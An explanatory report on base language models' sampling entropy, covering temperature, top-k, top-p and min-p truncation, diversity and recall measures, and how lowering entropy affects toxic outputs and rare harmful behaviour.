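# Controlling a Base Language Model's Sampling Entropy: Safety, Creativity and Knowledge Coverage

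## What are a base model and its sampling entropy?

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the text ends. A base model has been trained only on this prediction task, without the further training (post-training) that turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Sampling entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over possible outputs. It is zero when only one output can occur, and it rises as more outputs become about equally likely. Developers can reduce it by changing a sampling setting or by training the model further, but both methods can remove good answers along with bad ones.

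### Prediction and the training that follows it

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a text as a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining runs the model over a very large corpus and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that came next. The usual penalty for a token is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, and a model minimises the average penalty by matching the frequencies in the corpus. If one in twenty documents with a certain opening continues in a certain way, the ideal prediction for that continuation is 5%. This applies to insults and common misconceptions as well as to chemistry.

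*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, defines a base model as one that has had only pretraining. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from instructions paired with an assistant's target responses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, collected more than ten million such pairs for a small model at the video company Bilibili and kept fewer than 100,000.

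Preference tuning uses judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. They usually add a penalty (the KL penalty) for moving far from the model they started with (the reference model). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without training a second model.

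In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running generated code against tests. Training then raises the probability of answers that pass.

Olmo 3, an open model family with a public checkpoint for each training stage, illustrates the relative size of those stages. Its 7-billion-parameter base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The reasoning version was then trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Another branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

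### What developers now release as "base"

Base models have become harder to distinguish from assistants because many developers add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining data as more specialised than pretraining text, often including code, mathematics and material in instruction format. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models use instruction data at this stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that the coding models Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 were midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and material for multi-step AI agents.

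Two checkpoints that are both called base models can differ considerably in their training. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* presents a 400-billion-parameter model in three versions, two of them base models. TrueBase is a checkpoint after 10 trillion tokens. According to Arcee AI, it was trained without instruction data and predates the annealing phase, when training continues with ever smaller updates. The checkpoint described in *Trinity-Large-Base* was trained on 17 trillion tokens, including the annealing phase, but had no separate stages of instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's base model has also had midtraining, on 100 billion tokens.

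A little instruction data can substantially change a model's test scores. In a controlled experiment, Li and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint in two ways for 50,000 steps each, once on natural text and once with 7% instruction data added. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 43.75 to 51.21, and the score on grade-school mathematics from 12.81 to 28.89. It also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from 63.21 to 57.80. Their model has only 1.9 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. They released both kinds of model, Index-1.9B-Base and Index-1.9B-Pure, which is unusual.

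Assistant-style text can also enter a base model's training data through ordinary web text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and compares it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral learned partly from other models' outputs. A base model trained on assistant-style text may already have lost some of its spread, so comparing it with its post-trained version would underestimate how much post-training removes.

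### Entropy and temperature

Suppose a model assigns four possible next tokens, A to D, the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which here is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.41 + 0.22 = 1.65 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, the maximum for four. Raising 2 to the power H turns the entropy into an effective number of options: 2^1.65 is about 3.1, so the draw is as uncertain as a fair draw from 3.1 tokens.

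Temperature, T, reshapes the distribution before the draw:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Implementations get the same result by dividing the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum, 0.365, gives the new probabilities. At T = 2 the exponent is ½, so we take square roots instead.

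| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits per token) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.65 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 1.89 | 3.7 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but never their order. A is ten times as likely as D at T = 1, a hundred times as likely at T = 0.5 and about three times as likely at T = 2. When T drops from 1 to 0.5, D falls from one draw in 20 to one draw in 146, which helps if D is nonsense but hurts if D is a correct fact that few documents mention.

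The entropy is the same in either case, since the formula uses only the four probabilities and not which token is true. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates validity, the total probability on acceptable outputs, from diversity, the effective number of outputs within the acceptable set divided by the size of that set. If each of the four tokens is a complete answer and only C is wrong, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises validity from 0.85 to 0.94 and lowers diversity from 0.78 to 0.62. If only A is wrong, for example because it is a popular misconception, the same temperature change lowers validity from 0.50 to 0.32, with exactly the same fall in entropy.

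### Greedy decoding and truncation

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it returns A every time and the entropy is zero. Temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding as T goes to zero.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, A and B remain, with rescaled probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and the entropy is 0.95 bits. Holtzman and colleagues point out that no fixed k suits every context, because some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others allow only one. They propose top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, A and B add up to only 0.80, so C is kept too, which brings the sum to 0.95, and D is removed. The entropy is then 1.43 bits.

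Min-p, described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the highest token probability. In the example, a fraction of 0.2 sets the threshold at 0.10 and removes D, while a fraction of 0.1 sets it at 0.05 and narrowly keeps D. The paper compares min-p with top-p on a sentence about a rainbow that ends before the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. When applied after the temperature is raised to 3, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water" and "moisture".

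### Spread per token, per answer and in meaning

An answer is a chain of such draws, and its entropy is the sum of the per-token entropies, each averaged over the texts that could have come before. Ten steps like the one in the example add up to 16.5 bits, or about 91,000 effective answers. At T = 0.5, the same ten steps add up to 11.7 bits, or about 3,300 effective answers. The total depends as much on the answer's length as on the entropy per token. A 500-token answer at 0.2 bits per token has 100 bits in total, so sampling will almost never produce the same answer twice.

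Much of a model's sampling entropy may come from different wordings of the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a model may answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If these have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy over word strings is 1.57 bits and the entropy over meanings is zero. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names G12D. If each answer has probability 0.5 and the wording is fixed, both entropies are 1 bit. The entropy over word strings is therefore higher for the question about France, even though all the model's answers to it mean the same thing.

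Farquhar and colleagues tested how well entropy over meanings and entropy over word sequences predict which answers are wrong. Across 30 combinations of task and model, entropy over meanings scored 0.79 and entropy over word sequences scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How researchers measure the spread

The branching factor is a token-level measure. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) averages the per-token entropy over a whole output and converts it into an effective number, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. For the four-token example at T = 1, it is 3.1. The paper estimates it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, at T = 1 and top-p 0.9, so its figures describe a lightly truncated distribution. Its formula uses natural logarithms and this report uses bits, but the effective number is the same either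 way. A high branching factor may reflect only different wordings of the same content.

Counting meaning clusters avoids that problem. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. One can then count the clusters or compute semantic entropy, which is the entropy over their shares. The clustering is the method's weak point. In one of their examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although the difference probably did not matter for the question.

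Embedding distance measures how varied the answers are without grouping them into clusters. A separate model converts each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar content are close together, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs. Karouzos and colleagues compute it on 16 answers per prompt, where 0 means the answers are all identical and 1 means they are wholly dissimilar. The average saturates as the number of different kinds of answer grows. With two equally common and entirely different kinds it is 0.5, with four it is 0.75, and going from 20 kinds to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

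The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, doubles whenever the number of sorts doubles. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of n outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for nothing in common. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λᵢ yields numbers that sum to one, like probabilities, and the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If four answers form two pairs, with identical answers within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the score is 2. The score is an effective number of distinct outputs, ranging from 1 when all n outputs are the same to n when none have anything in common. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality, which makes sense because a set of unrelated, nonsensical answers would score very high.

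Correctness enters with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n answers, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Their code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% when it had 100. For one of the smaller models the best temperature rose from 0.2 at k = 1 to 0.8 at k = 100, because a hundred near-copies of one program are little better than one. Even so, pass@k registers only whether a correct answer turned up, and a model with a single correct method can score as high as a model with ten.

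### Why lower the entropy, and why keep it

The usual argument for lower entropy is that unrestricted sampling picks improbable tokens too often. Holtzman and colleagues found that tens of thousands of these tokens together receive too much probability. When they sampled without restriction from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the text drifted into incoherence as odd tokens became the context for more odd tokens. Factual errors can be similarly arbitrary. For example, when a user asks which protein the drug sotorasib targets, the random seed determines whether the answer is right. A base model has also had no safety training, so it still gives some probability to harmful text like that in its corpus.

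But Banayeeanzade and colleagues find valid and invalid tokens mixed together in the tail, so cutting it removes some of each. They also show concentration in a current assistant. When they asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it repeatedly returned Valparaíso in Chile. Such concentration is a defect for fiction or brainstorming. It can also reduce knowledge coverage, the range of valid facts, views and solutions that repeated sampling brings out of a model, because a fact in the position of token D may stop appearing.

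Some people use a base model as a statistical model of its corpus, to estimate how common something is or to extrapolate from past texts. Sharpening the distribution distorts these results. At T = 0.5, the example would give token A a probability of 68%, where the model's own estimate is 50%. Sharpening can also remove the disagreement between samples that reveals uncertainty. Semantic entropy flags the sotorasib question only because repeated answers conflict, whereas greedy decoding would return the same one of the two proteins every time, possibly the wrong one, with no sign of uncertainty.

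## What do temperature and truncation do to the range of outputs?

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a single next-token distribution. Of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is also the closest to the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. But an answer takes many draws, and neither result holds in general for the answer as a whole.

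### Tempering each token and tempering the whole text

In principle, one could temper the probability of the whole text, by raising P(text) to the power 1/T for every possible text and dividing by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of only 20 tokens, that sum has 10^100 terms. Software therefore tempers the next-token distribution at each step and moves on, a shortcut known as myopic tempering. Under it, a text has the probability

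P(text)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible tokens at step t. These sums depend on the tokens drawn so far, and this is where the two methods part. At T = 0.5, Z is a sum of squared probabilities, which is close to 1 if one token is nearly certain and 0.01 if a hundred tokens are equally likely. Dividing by a small number raises the result, so at low temperatures myopic tempering gives extra weight to texts that pass through uncertain steps.

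Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which this reverses the usual effect of temperature. Each token is 0 or 1, and the first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 0.51, which is nearly a coin flip. After a 0, it is 1 with probability only 0.01, so the text almost always continues with another 0. Working this out for both kinds of tempering gives:

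| Temperature | Share of "00", token by token | Entropy (bits per text), token by token | Share of "00", whole text | Entropy (bits per text), whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 1.553 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.480 | 1.519 | 0.644 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 1.549 | 0.485 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 1.723 | 0.392 | 1.75 |

Entropy rises steadily with temperature under whole-text tempering, but under token-by-token tempering it falls from 1.553 to 1.519 bits as T rises from 0.1 to 0.5. At T = 0.1, tempering widens the slight lead of 1 over 0 in the first position to 60% against 40%, and a text that starts with 1 still has an uncertain second token. At T = 0.5, the split is only 52% to 48%. The more even split adds 0.03 bits at the first token, but fewer texts start with 1 and reach the uncertain second token, which removes 0.06 bits.

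Greedy decoding has a related flaw. It takes the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable text. In this model it produces "11", which has probability 0.26, although "00" has probability 0.485.

The dip is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters for real language models. But it means the temperature setting can't be treated as a measure of how varied the answers are. They also cite experiments by Shih and colleagues in 2023, in which approximating whole-text tempering gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than token-level tempering.

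### Precision and recall

Entropy also rises when a model produces more nonsense. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's outputs with a reference distribution, such as the stories people write in response to a prompt. It measures precision, the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that the model's outputs cover.

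Recall needs some care, because a language model gives every token at least a minute probability. In principle it can produce any text at any temperature, so a recall that asked only whether an output was possible would always be 1. Verine and colleagues use a graded version from earlier work on image generators. If R is the reference distribution and Q the model's,

precision = Σ min(λ R(x), Q(x)), with λ large

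recall = Σ min(R(x), Q(x)/λ), with λ small

With λ = 0.2, an output counts fully towards recall if the model gives it at least a fifth of its reference probability, and proportionally less below that.

The four tokens A to D again have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. In this example, C is wrong, and A, B and D are right and equally common in the reference. At T = 1, precision is 0.85 and recall (at λ = 0.2) is 0.92. Lowering T to 0.5 raises precision to 0.94 but cuts recall to 0.70, because D's probability drops almost to zero. Raising T to 2 brings recall to 1 and lowers precision only to 0.79.

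Heat is cheap in this example because there is only one wrong token. In a real vocabulary, the wrong tokens outnumber the right ones by thousands to one at most steps, and Verine and colleagues analyse what follows from that. They assume a reference that spreads its probability evenly over K acceptable tokens out of a vocabulary of V. The model matches it everywhere except at two positions. At one of them it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at the other it leaks a small probability ε onto unacceptable tokens. A higher temperature helps at the first position and hurts at the second, where the share left on acceptable tokens is

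(1−ε)^(1/T) / [(1−ε)^(1/T) + (V/K − 1)^(1−1/T) × ε^(1/T)]

For example, let V = 100,000, K = 20 and ε = 0.01. At the first position, suppose ten acceptable tokens have probability 0.09 each and the ten neglected ones have probability 0.01 each.

| Temperature | A given neglected token at the first position | Any acceptable token at the second position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
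| 1.2 | 0.0138 | 0.918 | 0.0127 |
| 1.5 | 0.0188 | 0.556 | 0.0104 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.123 | 0.0031 |

Raising the temperature slightly makes the neglected texts more likely. At T = 2, the neglected token has become two and a half times as likely, but the chance of an acceptable second token has dropped to an eighth. Flattening the distribution raises the probability of all 99,980 unacceptable tokens, and these increases add up even though each token remains very improbable.

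Verine and colleagues derive a proposition of the same form. Precision falls as temperature rises. Recall falls once the temperature passes some point t₀, provided either that V is much larger than K or that the model already fits the reference well. The condition on fit makes sense because a good model has few neglected tokens to recover. A real text also has many positions where probability can leak. With ten such positions in the example, the chance of passing all of them is 90% at T = 1 and 42% at T = 1.2.

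Verine and colleagues estimated how sparse acceptable tokens are, using a Llama 3 model as a stand-in for the true distribution. They counted the tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability at the most open position in each text. This took 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.86% for stories. Reaching 99% took 8.08% and 24.9%, respectively. Most other positions are sparser, but the assumption that acceptable tokens are sparse clearly fits code better than fiction.

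They then measured precision and recall at different temperatures. For arithmetic, they trained a small transformer on 25,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers modulo 97 and made some digits rare in the training data. The full set of correct outputs is known, so recall is the share of that set that the model generates. For programming, they ran Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 165 competition problems, using pass@1 as precision and pass@100 minus pass@1 as recall. For stories, they converted generated and human texts into vectors and measured how much the two sets of vectors overlapped.

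Lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall in almost every case. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on code execution, whose precision did not change with temperature. In the arithmetic task, raising the temperature first increased recall and then reduced it to zero, as the analysis predicts. In programming and story writing, recall improved little or not at all before it fell.

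The programming task measures "recall" as pass@100 minus pass@1, so recall can fall even when the model solves just as many problems in a hundred attempts. For example, if pass@1 rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while pass@100 stays at 0.5, recall drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Part of the loss at low temperature could therefore be an artefact of the subtraction. The arithmetic task does not have this problem, and it shows the rise and fall most clearly.

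Verine and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained for recall before temperature (T) can trade between precision and recall. Lowering T can then increase precision, but raising it cannot add breadth that training left out.

### Why no cut-off separates good tokens from bad

If high temperature fails because it makes thousands of bad tokens more likely, truncation can help by removing them before sampling, but only if they all rank below the good tokens in probability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models from several families and found two faults in the distributions themselves.

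They call a token valid if at least one acceptable answer can follow it. A model is order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. Suppose a model has to name one of the five Great Lakes of North America, and treat each name as a single token with these made-up probabilities:

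| Rank | Token | Probability | Valid? | Share of kept tokens that are valid, if the cut comes here | Share of the five lakes still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superior | 0.60 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Michigan | 0.15 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Tahoe | 0.09 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Huron | 0.06 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Victoria | 0.04 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Erie | 0.03 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |
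| 7 | Winnipeg | 0.02 | no | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 8 | Ontario | 0.01 | yes | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A cut-off keeps everything above some rank. One that keeps Ontario also keeps Tahoe, Victoria and Winnipeg, because they rank higher. Excluding Tahoe also removes Huron, Erie and Ontario, which rank below it. Top-k, top-p and min-p all have this limitation because they differ only in how they set the cut-off rank. Changing the temperature doesn't remove the limitation, since temperature never changes the order.

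If the five lakes took the top five places, with probabilities 0.60, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04, the order would be perfect, and a cut after rank 5 would remove every wrong answer. The shape fault would remain, because Superior would still get 64% of the remaining probability, and the effective number of answers would be 3.0 out of 5. Raising the temperature could even out the five lakes, but only if the cut-off stayed at exactly rank 5, and a sampling rule cannot determine that five is the right number.

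Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested which fault occurs in practice by using a cut-off rule based on the number of valid tokens at each step, but not on which tokens were valid. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this rule reached full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p fell short only because they cut in the wrong place. When models had to produce random numbers that met a condition on their sum, even this rule fell short, which suggests that the models also ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

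Open-ended writing has no complete list of valid tokens, so the researchers took a story that began with "In" and forced each of many candidates as the next token. Qwen3.5-35B then finished each story greedily and graded it from 1 to 10. The token at rank 507, "ebriated", led to a story that opened with "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and scored 10. The token at rank 508 was a Chinese word, which landed in the middle of an English sentence, and that story scored 5. The story with "Darth", at rank 35,007, also scored 10.

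Texts counted as valid only if they were graded 9 or higher. On a sample of 100 texts, these labels agreed with human labels 80.9% of the time, so roughly one in five may be wrong. Such errors would make valid and invalid texts look mixed even in a perfectly sorted list. The examples suggest that much of the mixing is real, but the measured amount depends on the strict grading.

Larger models did only a little better. When the researchers required 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, truncation kept only a small share of the valid continuations, and that share did not rise steadily with model size. These losses multiply over a text. If each of ten steps keeps 80% of the valid continuations, about 11% of the valid texts remain reachable.

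The damage also shows up in finished texts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues allowed only valid tokens at the first two steps, then let the model generate normally. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best cut-off method at a validity of at least 0.8. The spread around each figure was about 0.15, so the gap is suggestive at most, but the intervention applied to only two tokens per text.

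Shape calibration is a demanding standard because it in effect requires all valid answers to be equally likely. A base model that reproduces its corpus would fail it wherever people write some answers more often than others. This objection doesn't apply to random digits, since the task calls for equal probabilities. But Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave a few three-digit sequences probabilities that were orders of magnitude higher than the rest, and raising the temperature moved more probability to invalid outputs than to the less likely valid sequences. For a story, uneven probabilities are a fault only if the user wants variety more than an accurate reflection of what people write.

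### From top-p to min-p

Top-k dates from 2018 and top-p from 2019. Both were meant to avoid the incoherence of unrestricted sampling and the repetitive, generic text that greedy decoding tends to produce.

Top-p can keep many unacceptable tokens when the temperature is high. In the example with 20 acceptable tokens out of 100,000, those 20 hold only 12% of the probability at T = 2, so top-p with a threshold of 90% also keeps about 88,600 unacceptable tokens. Min-p still keeps only the 20, because it removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, typically 5% or 10%, and each unacceptable token has only about 0.1% of the top token's probability.

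The effect of min-p depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. If min-p with fraction f comes after, a token is kept when its original probability is at least f^T times that of the top token. With f = 0.1, the threshold is 10% of the top token's probability at T = 1, 1% at T = 2 and 0.1% at T = 3. The pool of tokens therefore widens as the temperature rises, but much more slowly than under top-p. If min-p comes first, the pool is the same at every temperature.

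Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed min-p, reported large gains at high temperatures. On grade-school mathematics problems at T = 1.5, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Both methods scored higher at T = 0.7, where they differed little (35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.6% at T = 3 and top-p 0.5%. Min-p kept the output legible enough to contain an answer, but random guessing would score 25%, so there is little sign that it preserved any knowledge of science.

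The min-p paper also claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity in general. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) disputed this after reanalysing the original data. In the human evaluation, participants rated texts from min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling, but the min-p paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each alternative on quality and diversity at three temperatures, making twelve comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, and in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

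Nguyen and colleagues had instead pooled all settings into one test. Some of those settings used top-p with p = 0.1, which is nearly greedy because it usually leaves a single token. Schaeffer and colleagues read the participants' written comments and found that more people preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

They also repeated the mathematics test on a much larger scale, with base and post-trained models from four families, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings for each truncation method. They gave every method the same number of tries at finding a good setting, because a method with more tries can look better by luck. With equal tries, min-p scored about the same as the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. In a rerun with the standard format, min-p led for 2 of 12 models. This test measures only accuracy, so the human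 ratings are the main evidence against the claim that min-p increases diversity.

In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings to a table, withdrew a claim that 49,000 code repositories used min-p, and ran a new human study. The new study gave raters complete stories and more time to read them, used more sensible top-p values, and applied temperature before truncation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led only at T = 2 and T = 3, where its ratings for both quality and diversity were lower than at lower temperatures. In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature by arguing that users commonly choose a specific temperature.

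Both sides can be right because they make different comparisons. Min-p is a better choice than top-p for someone who has to sample at T = 2, as the arithmetic above shows, but it offers little or no gain to someone who can choose the temperature. The second comparison is the one that matters for keeping both quality and range. The results of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who let each method use its own best temperature and threshold, are consistent with this. At a validity of at least 0.8, top-k reached an embedding distance of 0.33, min-p 0.29 and top-p 0.25. With spreads of 0.12 to 0.14 around each figure, the results overlap too much to rank the methods.

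## Does lower entropy make a model safer?

The argument for low entropy depends on the assumption that harmful text is usually unlikely. After an ordinary prompt, a base model assigns some probability to insults, wild falsehoods and dangerous instructions, but less than to an ordinary continuation. Lowering the temperature then makes the harmful outputs rarer relative to the ordinary ones. If token D in the four-token example is the harmful one, halving the temperature cuts its probability from 5% to 0.7%.

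But entropy doesn't measure whether the likely continuations are harmful. Suppose a prompt is the start of an abusive rant, and the model gives one harmful continuation a probability of 0.40 and two harmless ones 0.35 and 0.25. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy but raises the probability of the harmful continuation to 0.46.

| Setting | Harmful share if the harmful token is unlikely (0.05) | Harmful share if it is the likeliest (0.40) |
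|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 12% | 37% |
| T = 1 | 5% | 40% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.7% | 46% |
| Top-k with k = 2, at T = 1 | 0% | 53% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

Entropy falls from the first row to the last in both columns, but the harmful token's share rises in one column and falls in the other. According to the temperature formula, a small reduction in temperature raises a token's share if its current probability is above one divided by the effective number of tokens, and lowers it otherwise. In the four-token example this threshold is 1/3.1, or 0.32, so only A's share rises. In the three-token example it is 0.34, and the harmful token's probability is above it, so its share rises.

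### Toxic text in the tail and at the head

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) found both cases in two base models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL. It measured toxicity with Perspective API, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. On 5,000 story-writing prompts, raising the top-p threshold made no difference to toxicity until it reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL. Most of the toxic tokens were therefore in the least likely 10% or 20% of the probability mass, and lower temperatures reduced toxicity.

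They then used the 5,000 most toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. With these prompts, the trends reversed, and narrower sampling produced more toxic text. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole text instead of choosing token by token, increased toxicity considerably.

The prompt affected toxicity far more than the top-k setting did. On the toxic prompts, narrowing top-k from 40 tokens to 10 raised GPT-2's average score only from 0.47 to 0.49. At k = 10, switching from story prompts to toxic prompts raised it from 0.22 to 0.49. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a later Google base model, likewise reports that the toxicity of the continuation closely follows that of the prompt.

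Even on story prompts, GPT-2's outputs scored higher for toxicity than its training text, which averaged 0.133. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's distribution being flatter than the corpus's, so that sampling picks unlikely, toxic text too often. If they are right, that is a good reason to sharpen the distribution. But story prompts may invite rougher text than the average web page, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from this comparison.

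The relation was weaker for a post-trained model. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found no clear correlation between toxicity and temperature from 0 to 1, although high temperatures tended to make highly toxic replies more likely.

### A small probability over many draws

Suppose each draw produces a harmful output with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful output in n draws is

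1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the first case, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 makes harmful outputs rare (p = 0.7% per draw), but the chance of getting at least one is still about 50% in 100 draws and 99.9% in 1,000.

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 still helps, because it cuts the expected number of harmful outputs in 1,000 draws from 50 to 7. How much safer that is depends on the harm. The damage from rude remarks adds up, so seven is much better than fifty. But one copy of working instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm, and a lower temperature mostly delays its appearance. Truncation can reduce the probability of a harmful output to zero, but it also removes acceptable tokens ranked below the harmful ones.

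Gehman and colleagues had five early base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, write 25 short continuations of each prompt with top-p at 0.9. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API scored it at 0.5 or higher. Depending on the model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 82% to 90% for toxic prompts and 44% to 60% for non-toxic prompts.

For 50% of non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of only 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce that result. The real average must be higher, because some prompts are much riskier than others and a prompt counts only once however many of its continuations are toxic. With no prompt, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing something toxic in 25 tries, or 1.6% per try.

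These rates depend on an imperfect detector. Perspective API reacts strongly to swearwords and overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities, so some of the flagged outputs were harmless. On machine-written text, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the researchers' judgements. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) still uses the prompts, and reports that an unmodified model had a toxic rate of 99.1% over 25 tries at T = 1 on 1,199 of the most challenging ones.

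### Forecasting rare outputs

A deployed model receives many different queries, and p varies enormously between them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the p of a single query its elicitation probability. If the model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that, out of a million queries, ten each have a 0.1 probability of producing a harmful output, and the rest each have a probability of 0.00000001. The chance of at least one harmful output is about 65%, and almost all of that risk comes from the ten queries. A safety test on 1,000 randomly chosen queries would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

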